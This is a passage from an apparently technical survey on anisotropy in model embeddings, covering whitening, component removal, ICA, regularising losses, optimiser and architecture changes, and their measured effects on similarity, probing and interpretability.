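Shrinkage is a common way to set the floor. It replaces Σ with (1 − a)Σ + amI, where m is the average eigenvalue and a is between 0 and 1. A dominant direction inflates m, which is 33.75 in the toy data. Shrinkage with a = 0.1 therefore adds 3.4 to every eigenvalue and leaves the dominant direction with 79% of the variance after whitening. With a = 0.01, the concept's share is 44%, close to the result for ε = 0.1. If massive activations cause the dominant direction, excluding the tokens that have them before computing m avoids the problem.

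### Removing components from real embeddings

In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) subtracted the mean from static word vectors such as word2vec and GloVe, then removed the top few principal components. Most of the variance left after centring lay in about eight dimensions. The corrected vectors did better on several tests, including word similarity and sorting words into categories.

*Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (Bihani and Rayz, 2021) extended the method to contextual embeddings. The top ten components held 17% to 24% of the variance in BERT, but up to 97% in GPT-2. Removing them is therefore a much more drastic correction in GPT-2 than in BERT.

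Their algorithm, as printed, can also introduce a new offset, because it subtracts the mean first but then computes the part to remove from the original, uncentred vector. In the toy data, this subtracts the offset of 30 twice, so all embeddings end up with a loud value of −30 and their average cosine is above 0.998. Computing the projection from the centred vector avoids this.

More recently, *Meaning Contracts* (Godoy Ortiz, 2026) tested whether removing components brings out similarity in meaning. Godoy Ortiz wrote 1,200 sentences in five languages about 40 concepts, such as "hot", from ten domains, then averaged each sentence's token vectors and compared three groups of sentence pairs: same concept, same domain but different concept, and different domain. Each group contained several categories, such as pairs within one language and pairs across languages. A layer passed if every same-concept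 category had a higher average cosine similarity than every same-domain category, and every same-domain category had a higher average than every different-domain category.

The table also shows a retrieval test at the middle layer, in which the task was to find the matching sentence in another language among 40 candidates.

| Model | Layers that pass, original | Layers that pass, corrected | Retrieval, original | Retrieval, corrected |
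|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0% | 21% | 17.5% | 40.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 59% | 22.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0% | 76% | 34.6% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5% | 19% | 22.0% | 33.0% |

The corrected layer figures come from removing eight components in Pythia and five in each of the other three models. Removing fewer than four was not enough. With four removed, all four models had some layers that passed, but Pythia had none with five or six removed and had passing layers consistently only with seven or more.

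The data's five languages may explain why removing components made no difference until four were removed. The averages of five languages, once centred, span at most four dimensions, and Godoy Ortiz found that language dominated the original geometry. The first four components may therefore be mostly the directions that separate the languages. Subtracting each language's own mean would test this and delete less information. In a collection of English texts, the top components would represent something else, so we can't assume that removing the same number would work.

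Whitening the embeddings of the same sentences gave a different order of distances. Godoy Ortiz whitened only the 128 leading components because the smaller eigenvalues were too unreliable. Close translations were nearest to each other, but freely worded sentences about the same concept were further apart than sentences from different domains. This order held in 84% to 100% of layers. Whitening magnifies all low-variance differences, including small differences in wording. The sentences themselves could also have contributed to the result, if those about different concepts often shared a frame such as "the object is …" and paraphrases did not. Removing components works better here for finding related sentences, and truncated whitening works better for finding exact translations.

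Whitening has been used for longer on sentence embeddings. Acharya and colleagues credit Su and colleagues (2021) and Huang and colleagues (2021) with showing that it improves sentence embeddings. Acharya and colleagues suggest that it works by amplifying the low-variance directions where concepts tend to lie, but they located those concepts in the spectrum of the output embeddings, not the sentence embeddings. The benefit also depends on the model. In Hämmerl and colleagues' multilingual retrieval study, whitening helped the original XLM-R far more than the version fine-tuned for sentence embeddings.

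### Why whitened axes are not yet interpretable

Whitening equalises the variances but doesn't determine the axes. If z is a whitened embedding and R is any rotation, then Rz is also whitened, because its covariance is RIRᵀ = I. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) also shows that the rotation preserves every dot product. PCA and ZCA whitening differ only in their axes, so they give identical cosines and distances.

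Uncorrelated coordinates can still mix concepts. Rotating the loud and concept axes of the whitened toy data by 45 degrees gives two uncorrelated coordinates, each with variance 1 and each an equal mixture of the concept and an irrelevant quantity.

PCA whitening uses the principal components as axes, while ZCA whitening keeps each new coordinate as close as possible to an original one. ZCA is therefore better for studying individual coordinates, provided that the original coordinates mean something. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do by comparing pairs of language models. For each coordinate of one model, the study found the most strongly correlated coordinate of the other and measured the correlation on new sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random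 rotation, a small gap that appeared in all 12 comparisons. Original coordinates also matched brain recordings and linguistic features better than rotated ones did. The original coordinates are therefore not arbitrary, but most of the match remains after rotation.

### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) chooses the rotation using information that the covariance leaves out. It first whitens the embeddings, then looks for the rotation that makes the distribution of values along each axis as far from normal as possible. This is because a sum of independent quantities tends to be closer to normal than the quantities themselves, so an axis that is far from normal is less likely to be a mixture.

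In the toy data, ICA can recover the concept by rotating an axis until its excess kurtosis is as far from 0 as possible. Excess kurtosis is one measure of distance from a normal distribution, and it is 0 when the distribution is normal. It is −1.28 on the concept axis, where the values form two clumps, 0 on the loud axis, and −0.32 on a 45-degree mixture of the two. ICA cannot separate the loud axis from the near-silent one, because both are normally distributed and every axis in their plane has an excess kurtosis of 0.

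ICA favours features that are rare and strong. A feature with one value on 1% of tokens and another value on the rest has an excess kurtosis of about 95. Such features are often easy to describe from examples, but massive activations are also rare and strong. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) reduces their influence by scaling every activation vector to length 1 before fitting. With a million GPT-2 activations per layer, the fit converged in 2 of 12 layers without scaling and in 8 with it. Counting fits in which 95% of the components had settled raised the number with scaling to 10.

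There is good evidence that ICA axes are easier to name than the axes of other whitened embeddings, at least for static word vectors. Yamagiwa and colleagues took the five words with the highest values on each axis and added an unrelated word as an intruder. Their score is higher when the intruder stands out more clearly. It was 1.04 for ZCA, 1.13 for PCA whitening, 1.26 for varimax (an older rotation method) and 1.57 for ICA. The word vectors came from a method whose training objective depends only on dot products, so there is little reason to expect their original coordinates to be meaningful. ZCA's low score therefore doesn't conflict with the results for language models.

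Yamagiwa and colleagues also fitted ICA separately to word vectors in several languages and matched the resulting axes. When they used the matched axes to translate English words, the correct word ranked first 19% of the time, compared with 1% for PCA. A rotation fitted to known translations reached 85%, but it fell to 19% after the vectors were randomly rotated and rescaled, while ICA stayed at 19%. ICA therefore finds some structure that the languages share, and the result doesn't depend on the original coordinates. The paper's title calls the axes universal, which is too strong a claim for an accuracy of 19%.

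For language models, Liu and Han sampled 50 components from each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. Expert annotators examined the tokens with extreme values on each component and tested their guesses on new prompts. The annotators found a usable label for 142 of the 150 components and were highly confident about 127. One GPT-2 component, labelled "after", scored −22.4 on that word in a test sentence and −1.0 with "when" in its place. A second expert wrote new prompts for the 127 confident labels and judged 121 supported and six partly supported.

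The audit shows that most ICA components respond to something people can describe, but not how much better they are than other axes, because the annotators did not label principal components or random directions in the same way. The second expert also saw the original labels. In a separate comparison, classifiers restricted to a few ICA components were more accurate in all three models than classifiers restricted to the same number of principal components.

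### The inner product based on output embeddings

Park and colleagues (2024) proposed a form of whitening that uses the model's output embeddings. They wanted an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently, such as male–female and English–French, lie at right angles. Acharya and colleagues compute it as

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀM⁻¹v

where M is, as before, the average of eᵢeᵢᵀ over the output embeddings, plus λI. This equals (M^(−1/2)u) · (M^(−1/2)v), which is the ordinary dot product after ZCA whitening with a floor of λ. The only differences from the whitening described above are that the matrix comes from the output embeddings and that it includes their mean.

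The formula suits differences between output embeddings, but activations need the opposite scaling. If M^(−1/2) multiplies the output embedding e, then M^(1/2) must multiply the activation h to keep the logit e·h unchanged. The squared length of a change v in the activation is then vᵀMv, which is the average squared change that v causes in the logits.

Acharya and colleagues tested whether this whitening helps to carry concept directions from one language to another. Their method has four steps:

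1. Compute M separately from the tokens of the source and target languages, and whiten each language's vectors with its own M^(−1/2).
2. Find the rotation Q that best aligns the two whitened sets.
3. Convert a source direction v into a predicted target direction, M_target^(1/2) Qᵀ M_source^(−1/2) v.
4. Measure the cosine between the prediction and the direction computed directly in the target language.

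The matched-spectrum control replaced each M with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors. If the real eigenvectors are meaningful axes, the real version should do better than the random one. Across 17 models and four language pairs (68 combinations), the real version beat a plain rotation without whitening 50.3% of the time. The random version did so 51.0% of the time, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.95).

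Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit comes from damping large directions, whatever they mean, and not from recovering meaningful axes. The data fit the claim about meaningful axes better than the claim about damping. Neither version did better than a plain rotation, so there is no benefit to explain. The random version also damps random directions rather than the large ones.

The test may have been too weak to detect an effect, because its λ of 0.1 could be large compared with the eigenvalues. In a small GPT-2-style model that Shravan trained, the embeddings had a standard deviation of 0.026 after training, so the average eigenvalue was about 0.0007. If the 17 models are similar, adding 0.1 makes most eigenvalues nearly equal, and both versions do almost the same as the plain rotation. The average change in cosine was only about 0.001 for each, which is consistent with this. M^(−1/2)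 is also the wrong scaling for the concept directions, which were differences between activations. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this method than against the inner product itself.

The control is still worth using to test claims that whitening has recovered meaningful axes. It compares whitening with a version that keeps the eigenvalues but uses random eigenvectors.

### Transforming a copy and editing the model

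All these corrections are safe on a copy of the embeddings, because the model never uses the corrected values. Inside the model, later layers depend on the original scale and the dominant directions. When Delisle and Tan replaced the value along the first principal component (PC1) in Qwen-2.5-7B with its average, the model's loss more than tripled.

A direction found in a corrected copy therefore needs converting before a researcher uses it in the model, and the conversion depends on its purpose. If z = A(x − μ), then:

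- a probe with weights a on z has weights Aᵀa on x
- a displacement δ in z corresponds to a displacement A⁻¹δ in x

In the whitened toy data, a step of 1 along the low-variance axis corresponds to a step of 0.01 in the original embedding. Adding the whitened vector to an original activation without first converting the vector back would move the activation by 1, or 100 standard deviations, along that axis.

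For this reason, Liu and Han use separate matrices for reading component scores and writing changes back. The writing matrix returns vectors scaled for activations of length 1, so an edit has to be multiplied by the length of the original activation. Rebuilding the whole activation from the components also loses information if the fit has fewer components than the model has dimensions. Adding only the intended change to the original activation avoids that loss.

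### Common errors

Fitting a correction to the test data can create or erase structure. An extreme case is whitening N embeddings with their own covariance when N is no larger than the number of dimensions. If the embeddings are linearly independent, whitening along the N − 1 components with nonzero variance gives every pair the same cosine, −1/(N − 1), which erases all information about which embeddings are similar. Full whitening would have done this to the 1,200 sentences in Godoy Ortiz's experiment, since the models have 2,048 to 3,072 dimensions.

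Keeping 128 components avoided that problem, but the result still depended partly on the sentences used to estimate the covariance. When Godoy Ortiz estimated the covariance from other concepts or domains, close translations remained the nearest category in all 92 configurations tested, but the full order of categories held in only 41.

Estimating a covariance matrix accurately takes many more samples than dimensions. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction. With N independent samples in d dimensions, the estimated eigenvalues range from about (1 − √(d/N))² to (1 + √(d/N))². With four samples per dimension, or about 16,000 tokens for embeddings of width 4,096, the eigenvalues range from 0.25 to 2.25. Whitening then gives new embeddings a variance of 4 in some directions and 0.44 in others, although the true variances were equal. With 100 samples per dimension, the range narrows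 to 0.81 to 1.21. Neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent, so real text requires more of them for the same accuracy.

ICA is at least as demanding. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 25 embedding models on data sets of 80 to 5,000 text pairs. Fits with many components failed to converge or showed no clear signal, so the main results use only 32. In one multilingual model, a single one of these 32 components held much of the difference between English sentences and their French translations.

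A correction fitted to one layer or domain may also fail on another. If the standard deviation of the low-variance axis rose from 0.01 to 0.1 in the next layer, the old whitening matrix would give that axis a variance of 100, about 98% of the total. The correction would then have created the kind of dominant direction it was meant to remove. With a variance floor of 0.1, the axis would have a variance of 0.1 instead. Computing the covariance of corrected held-out embeddings reveals such failures, because it should be close to the identity matrix after full whitening.

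## Training models to spread variance and decorrelate features

Researchers can also reduce anisotropy during training by adding a term to the loss, changing the optimiser or changing the architecture. Removing a common offset from the output embeddings this way takes little extra compute and is mostly harmless. Training a pretrained language model to have a more even spectrum has usually lowered its performance, and there is little evidence that such training makes concepts easier to find.

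### The cosine penalty

Gao and colleagues, who described the narrow cone in 2019, proposed penalising the average cosine between output embeddings. Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2022), in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*, write the penalty as

R = (λ/N²) × (sum of ŵᵢ · ŵⱼ over all pairs with i ≠ j)

where ŵᵢ is the embedding of token i scaled to length 1 and N is the size of the vocabulary. If m is the mean of the scaled embeddings, the sum equals N²‖m‖² − N, so

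R = λ(‖m‖² − 1/N)

The penalty therefore depends only on the mean. Two clouds centred on zero get the same penalty even if one is isotropic and the other has a PC1 share of 99%.

Rudman and Eickhoff saw this when they applied the penalty to last-layer activations while fine-tuning BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT. The mean moved towards zero, mostly because one coordinate changed. But IsoScore*, which measures how even the spectrum is on a scale from 0 to 1, was still only 0.004 to 0.007 after training on film reviews.

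### Contrastive losses

Contrastive training uses two versions of each input, such as two crops of one photograph. It pulls their embeddings together and pushes the embeddings of different inputs apart. For an embedding z, its partner z⁺ and a temperature τ, the usual loss is

L = −z·z⁺/τ + log Σⱼ exp(z·zⱼ/τ)

All embeddings have length 1, and the sum runs over the partner and the other inputs in the batch. The first term encourages agreement between the two versions. The second term grows when z is close to many other embeddings, so minimizing it favours an even spread over the sphere.

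The second term, unlike the cosine penalty, depends on the spectrum as well as the mean. If the embeddings have mean zero and their dot products are small compared with τ, the term's average is approximately a constant plus 1/(2τ²P), where P is the participation ratio. Spreading the variance over more directions raises P and lowers the loss.

### Decorrelation losses

Barlow Twins, a 2021 method for training image encoders, also uses two versions of each image. Let Cᵢⱼ be the correlation, over a batch, between coordinate i in the first version and coordinate j in the second. The loss is

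L = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ² (with j ≠ i in the second sum)

The first term makes each coordinate agree across the two versions. The second penalises correlations between different coordinates.

VICReg, a related method, adds two terms to the squared distance between the two versions:

- **Variance:** the average over coordinates of max(0, 1 − sₖ), where sₖ is the standard deviation of coordinate k. This term stops a coordinate from becoming constant.
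- **Covariance:** the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix, divided by the number of coordinates.

A decorrelation term penalises correlations between features. Suppose coordinate a is +1 if a photograph shows the sea and −1 if it doesn't, and coordinate b does the same for sand. Each is +1 for half the photographs, and they agree on 90% of them, so their correlation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Their correlation matrix has eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2. Its two off-diagonal entries are both 0.8, so the Barlow Twins term is 2 × 0.8² = 1.28 before multiplying by λ.

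A network can reduce this term to zero without losing information by replacing b with

c = (b − 0.8a)/0.6

Coordinates a and c are uncorrelated and have variance 1. But c is +3 for sand without sea, −3 for sea without sand, and ±0.33 for everything else, so it no longer indicates sand. A linear probe can still recover sand exactly as 0.8a + 0.6c. The probe's direction for sand has a cosine of 0.8 with the direction for sea, which equals the correlation between the two concepts. When concepts occur together in the data, decorrelation therefore prevents each from having its own axis.

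Both methods usually compute these terms on the output of an extra network that researchers discard after training, so the embeddings they keep may still have correlated coordinates.

### LeJEPA's random projections

LeJEPA, the 2025 method that Balestriero and LeCun based on their lemmas about probes, constrains the whole distribution. It combines a loss for predicting one view of an input from another with a test of whether the embeddings follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution:

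1. Choose random directions of length 1 in embedding space.
2. Project the batch of embeddings onto each direction, which gives one list of numbers per direction.
3. Compare each list with a Gaussian distribution of mean 0 and variance 1, and add the mismatch to the loss.

The comparison uses the characteristic function, which is the average of exp(itu) over the projected values u. For the target distribution, it equals exp(−t²/2). If every projection matches the target, the full distribution must match too. The amount of computation grows only linearly with the batch size and the number of dimensions.

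With only a few random projections, this test would hardly detect an axis on which two classes form separate clumps, although in principle it rules out such an axis because the values along it are not Gaussian. The toy data's concept axis has an excess kurtosis of −1.28. If it were one of 768 independent axes with equal variance and the others were Gaussian, a random projection would have an average excess kurtosis of only about −0.000006. A dominant direction is much easier to detect because it makes the variance of the projections differ greatly from one random direction to another.

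The next table compares the losses on three two-dimensional point clouds. The first has mean (10, 10) and variance 1 in each coordinate. The second is centred on zero and has uncorrelated coordinates with variances 100 and 1. The third is the second cloud rotated by 45 degrees.

| Loss | Offset only | Unequal variances | Unequal variances, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine penalty | Penalised | No penalty | No penalty |
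| Contrastive, second term | Penalised | Penalised | Penalised |
| Barlow Twins, second term | No penalty | No penalty | Penalised |
| VICReg, variance and covariance | No penalty | No penalty | Penalised |
| LeJEPA's Gaussian test | Penalised | Penalised | Penalised |

The last two clouds have the same spectrum, but Barlow Twins and VICReg penalise only the rotated one. Barlow Twins standardises each coordinate before computing correlations, and VICReg's variance term sets a minimum for each coordinate's spread but no maximum. A model can therefore satisfy a decorrelation loss and still have an outlier coordinate.

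### Changing the optimiser

Coupled Adam leaves the loss alone and removes the offset that Adam's unequal step sizes create in the token embeddings. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk change one step of the usual algorithm. For each token i with gradient gᵢ:

1. Update the running average of the gradient, mᵢ ← β₁mᵢ + (1 − β₁)gᵢ.
2. Update the running average of its square, vᵢ ← β₂vᵢ + (1 − β₂)gᵢ².
3. Correct both for having started at zero.
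4. Replace every vᵢ with the average ν over the whole vocabulary.
5. Move the embedding by −η mᵢ/(√ν + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant.

Step 4, the new one, gives all tokens the same step size relative to their gradients, so the updates again sum to zero. All other parameters use ordinary Adam.

The table shows the four largest pairs of runs. The offset is the length of the mean embedding divided by the average embedding length. Accuracy is an average over seven benchmarks, and word similarity is the correlation (× 100) between embedding cosines and human ratings.

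| Model and training tokens | Optimiser | Test loss | Accuracy | Offset | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, 26 billion | Adam | 2.433 | 40.2% | 45% | 53 |
| | Coupled | 2.448 | 39.6% | 3% | 66 |
| 2.6B, 52 billion | Adam | 2.257 | 45.1% | 40% | 55 |
| | Coupled | 2.273 | 44.1% | 6% | 66 |
| 1.3B, 105 billion | Adam | 2.278 | 44.6% | 43% | 52 |
| | Coupled | 2.277 | 44.7% | 9% | 67 |
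| 2.6B, 210 billion | Adam | 2.131 | 49.0% | 41% | 54 |
| | Coupled | 2.129 | 49.2% | 14% | 67 |

Coupled Adam made the larger models slightly worse in the shorter runs and made practically no difference in the longer ones. Each of these settings had only one run per optimiser, so a difference of 0.002 in loss could easily be chance. The results were better in small models, which had three runs per setting. With 125 million parameters and 20 billion tokens, for example, the loss fell from 3.03 to 2.97. The gain in word similarity is consistent across all sizes. Subtracting the mean from the ordinary embeddings before comparing words would show how much of that gain requires a new optimiser.

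Two further experiments suggest that the isotropy of the embedding table is a poor indicator of model quality. In the first, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk multiplied the embeddings' step size by factors from about 0.18 to 5.7. The table's isotropy score ranged from 0.97 to 0.01, while the loss stayed between 2.97 and 2.99. In the second, training the embeddings with plain gradient descent and momentum gave isotropy scores of 0.98 to 0.99, higher than with Coupled Adam, but also a higher loss.

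### Centring the output embeddings

Stollenwerk and colleagues remove the offset more directly. One version of their method, μ-centring, subtracts the mean μ from every output embedding after each training step. The other, μ-loss, adds λ‖μ‖² to the loss, with λ = 0.0001.

They wanted to prevent the large logits that make training unstable. They trained models with 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates and measured how far the loss rose, on average, above its value at the best rate. Without weight tying, the increase was 0.31 to 0.51 for ordinary training and 0.03 to 0.06 for either form of centring. Logit soft-capping, which limits the logits to a fixed range, did about as well. The more common z-loss, which penalises the squared logarithm of the softmax denominator, was less reliable, with increases of 0.03 to 0.24.

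Centring can also reduce anisotropy without changing what a model represents. Without weight tying, subtracting μ leaves the hidden activations unchanged apart from rounding, so a probe trained on them would give the same result.

### Register tokens and changes to attention

Architectural changes can prevent massive activations from dominating the spectrum. According to Delisle and Tan, Darcet and colleagues (2024) found that vision transformers reuse uninformative background patches for internal computation, which gives those patches very long vectors. Adding register tokens gives the model somewhere else to store the results. Jiang and colleagues (2025) then found that a trained model can also use a register. Their method identifies the neurons that produce the long vectors and moves their output to an added token.

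Delisle and Tan compared both approaches in DINOv2-base. They trained SAEs on patches from 512 images, leaving out the register tokens.

| Version of DINOv2 | PC1 share | Longest vector ÷ median | SAE error, total | SAE error outside PC1 | Features shared between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 57 | 1.3% | 34.3% | 29% |
| Register added later, 2 neurons moved | 75.7% | 19 | 8.5% | 34.9% | 25% |
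| Register added later, 50 neurons moved | 4.0% | 2.3 | 41.5% | 42.9% | 14% |
| Trained with four registers | 4.0% | 1.7 | 42.8% | 44.1% | 16% |

With registers, the total error better reflects the error outside PC1, because PC1 no longer dominates the variance. However, registers did not make the SAEs better. In the two versions with a PC1 share of 4%, the error outside PC1 was 9 to 10 percentage points higher than in the standard model, and only about half as many features recurred between runs. This may be because the very long vectors also varied along a few other directions that an SAE could easily reconstruct, so removing those vectors left only the variation that was harder to reconstruct.

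The corresponding change in language models lets an attention head contribute almost nothing to the output without using an attention sink. Gated attention, which researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in 2025, multiplies a head's output by a learned gate that can be close to zero. They reported weaker sinks and smaller massive activations. GPT-OSS also has a design of this kind, but it still has massive activations.

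### Wider spread and lower perplexity

*On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (Li, Livescu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known recent evidence in favor of spreading embeddings. It defines dispersion as the average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between final-layer vectors, so dispersion mainly measures their common offset.

Researchers computed the perplexity of 100,000 text segments, grouped segments of similar perplexity and measured how dispersed the vectors were in each group. Segments that a model predicted well had more dispersed vectors. This held for models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families.

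The main comparison is between texts within one model, so it doesn't show that more dispersed models are better. Good prediction could also cause dispersion. When a model gives one next token a high probability, its final vector has to score that token well above the rest, and the likely token differs between texts. When the probability is spread over many tokens, the vector has to give them similar scores, so the vectors for different texts may be similar. The correlation was strongest in the deepest layers and unclear in the early ones, which fits this explanation.

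During the training of Llama-3.2-1B, vectors moved further apart as the loss fell, even among contexts that continued with the same ten words. Ranking nine Qwen models by the spread of their output embeddings for digits, combined with the distance of those embeddings from ordinary words, gave the same order as ranking them by accuracy in mathematics. Both results are correlations, and a model that has learned more could also differ in many other ways.

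To test the effect directly, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small with a loss that rewards dispersion:

L = prediction loss − λ × (average cosine distance)

Apart from a constant, this is the cosine penalty of Gao and colleagues, applied to hidden states instead of output embeddings. The table shows test perplexity after 1,000 steps. In the mixed setting, the reward applied only to pairs with one Wikipedia token and one code token.

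| Learning rate | Wikipedia only | With reward | Wikipedia in the mix | With reward | Code in the mix | With reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 111.3 | 108.2 | 171.7 | 158.8 | 23.8 | 22.3 |
| 0.0007 | 96.7 | 93.6 | 175.7 | 150.2 | 22.8 | 20.8 |
| 0.0005 | 83.0 | 82.0 | 166.9 | 155.2 | 22.1 | 20.5 |

On Wikipedia alone, the reward lowered perplexity by 1 to 3 points, whereas halving the learning rate lowered it by 28. These models were also far from fully trained, so the reward may speed up early learning without improving the final model.

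The larger gains in the mixed setting don't support isotropy. When each vector is scaled to unit length, the average cosine between the two kinds of text is the dot product of their means, so the reward is largest when the two means point in opposite directions. Pushing them apart adds variance along the line between them, which can make the spectrum less even.

### LeJEPA's probing results

Balestriero and LeCun report that a linear probe on a frozen large vision transformer trained with LeJEPA reaches 79% accuracy on ImageNet. They also trained smaller networks directly on specialised data. With one labelled example per class of galaxy, one of these networks scored 31.1%, compared with 30.2% for DINOv3, a leading general-purpose image model.

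These results show that training towards an isotropic Gaussian can produce useful embeddings, but they don't isolate the effect of isotropy. The models in the galaxy comparison also had different training data, because DINOv3 learned from ordinary photographs. A fairer test would vary only the target spectrum and keep the data, network and prediction loss the same. Das and Chaudhari also argue that the features LeJEPA learns are not isotropic.

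### Fine-tuning for more or less isotropy

Rudman and Eickhoff came closest to that test in language models. During fine-tuning, they added λ(1 − IsoScore*) to the loss, with IsoScore* computed from the token vectors of all layers together. This term encourages an even spectrum when λ is positive and discourages it when λ is negative. They trained three models on nine tasks, with five random seeds for each. The next table shows the scores averaged over the tasks.

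| Model | No penalty | Less isotropy (negative λ) | Cosine penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 80.0 | 80.5 | 78.7 |
| BERT | 78.2 | 78.5 | 77.7 |
| DistilBERT | 75.2 | 75.4 | 74.8 |

Discouraging isotropy raised the score in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task, but by only 0.35 points on average. Rudman and Eickhoff tuned λ and another setting that the ordinary runs did not have, so part of this small gain may come from picking the best of more attempts. The trend across positive and negative values of λ is more convincing, with performance tending to fall as isotropy rose, most clearly for question answering, textual entailment and sentence similarity.

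Ding and colleagues found no consistent benefit from encouraging isotropy either. They tested the cosine penalty and spectrum control, which pushes the singular values of the output matrix towards a slowly decaying curve. On nine language-understanding tasks, models trained with these methods were significantly better in only two comparisons. With spectrum control, some models gave the same answer to every example.

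In English-to-Romanian translation, spectrum control raised the isotropy score from 0.88 to 1.00 but lowered the BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, from 26.2 to 22.9. In German-to-English translation, it lowered BLEU from 22.8 to about 16.3. The cosine penalty had little effect on BLEU or the isotropy score, so its result provides little evidence about the effect of isotropy.

All these experiments fine-tuned pretrained models, whose weights had already adapted to the existing spectrum. Changing the spectrum during a short fine-tuning run could hurt performance even if a model trained with the new spectrum from the start would do well. Rudman and Eickhoff acknowledge this limitation and suggest applying their penalty during pretraining.

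### Do clusters rule out isotropy?

Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, offer a mathematical reason to expect harm. They argue that embeddings can't be isotropic and also form clear clusters, and that linear classification needs clusters. The argument runs as follows:

1. Clear clusters have small distances within each class and large distances between classes. The silhouette score measures this by comparing each point's average distance to its own class with its average distance to the nearest other class.
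2. The variance along a principal component is proportional to the sum of squared differences along it over all pairs of points.
3. IsoScore is highest when the list of variances V = (V₁, …, V_d) has a cosine of 1 with a list of ones.
4. Mickus and colleagues treat this cosine as proportional to the total of all squared distances.
5. Isotropy would then require large distances within classes, while clusters require small ones.

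The fourth step doesn't hold. The cosine is

(V₁ + … + V_d) / (√d ‖V‖)

Doubling every distance multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 4, so IsoScore stays the same. The score depends on whether the variances are equal. Mickus and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore the denominator.

Three equally common classes in two dimensions are a counterexample. If each class collapses to a different corner of an equilateral triangle, the clusters are perfect and the variance is the same in every direction, so IsoScore is 1.

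A weaker version of the claim is correct. Tight clusters conflict with isotropy when there are far fewer classes than dimensions, as in most classification tasks. The means of K classes span at most K − 1 dimensions, so if every class collapses to a point, the other directions have no variance and IsoScore can't exceed (K − 2)/(d − 1). With ten classes in 768 dimensions, the limit is about 0.01.

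But linear classification doesn't require tight clusters. Suppose we add 767 irrelevant axes to the toy data's concept axis, each with the same total variance of 1.25. The cloud is then perfectly isotropic, and a probe on the concept axis is still 97.7% accurate. The silhouette score is only about 0.001, because the irrelevant axes account for almost all the distance between any two points.

Mickus and colleagues also trained sentence and word embeddings directly, as free parameters, on four classification tasks. During training, the silhouette score rose and IsoScore fell. The rank correlation between the two was below −0.998 in every task, but any quantity that rises steadily during training will have a rank correlation near −1 with one that falls steadily. The experiment shows that training a classifier can reduce isotropy, but it doesn't show that keeping the embeddings isotropic would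 reduce accuracy, least of all on new examples, which it did not include.

### How the findings fit together

Some of the disagreement disappears when we distinguish the two kinds of anisotropy. Two tight clusters at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have an average cosine of about zero, so they count as widely dispersed, but their IsoScore is 0. As a model learns to separate two classes, its embeddings could therefore become both more dispersed and less isotropic. The findings of Li and colleagues and of Rudman and Eickhoff would then both be true of the same model.

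The benefit of isotropy also depends on the task. A classifier can learn to give unhelpful directions little or no weight, but cosine similarity has no learned weights, so a few dominant directions can determine the result. Mickus and colleagues point out that most reported benefits of isotropy come from similarity, retrieval and cross-lingual transfer, which all depend on ranking distances. This agrees with the evidence from correcting embeddings after training, which leaves the model unchanged.

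Nearly the same penalty on final hidden states slightly improved perplexity in a GPT-2 trained from scratch but reduced average scores in all three fine-tuned models. The stage of training may explain the difference. A new network can adapt to the penalty as it learns, while a pretrained one has to undo an offset that its other weights already depend on. The tasks and models also differed, so confirming this would take an experiment that varies only the stage.

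### Effects on interpretability

Few of these studies directly measure whether a researcher can read concepts more easily, which higher accuracy doesn't guarantee. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, trained probes for word meaning on two Llama models before and after extra training. They first let each token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, then added either unsupervised or supervised contrastive training. The probes tested properties such as whether a noun is animate and whether a word has the same sense in two sentences.

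Unsupervised contrastive training lowered the average cosine between random words, while supervised training raised it. The supervised models generally had the most accurate probes, so greater anisotropy, at least as measured by average cosine, did not make these properties harder to decode. However, the supervised models also learned from labelled pairs, which may have improved how well they encoded meaning regardless of anisotropy. The main results come from probes with a hidden layer, so they are weaker evidence about concept directions than linear probes would provide.

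One test in the study involved deciding whether a word had the same sense in two sentences. After either kind of contrastive training, the cosine between the word's two vectors became the most consistent input for this decision. Contrastive training can thus make distances more meaningful even when it leaves a large common offset.

Balestriero and LeCun show images in which the principal components of LeJEPA's features line up with meaningful parts of the image, but they give no score for comparing this alignment with other models. LeJEPA aims for isotropic features, and a perfectly isotropic distribution has no preferred principal components. The features in these images must therefore still vary more in some directions than in others.

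Adding a register to an already trained DINOv2 is the cleanest comparison, because most of the network stays the same while PC1's share of the variance falls from 96% to 4%. SAEs trained afterwards reconstructed the remaining variance less well and agreed less between runs. The experiment did not test whether people could name the features more easily or whether interventions on them worked better.
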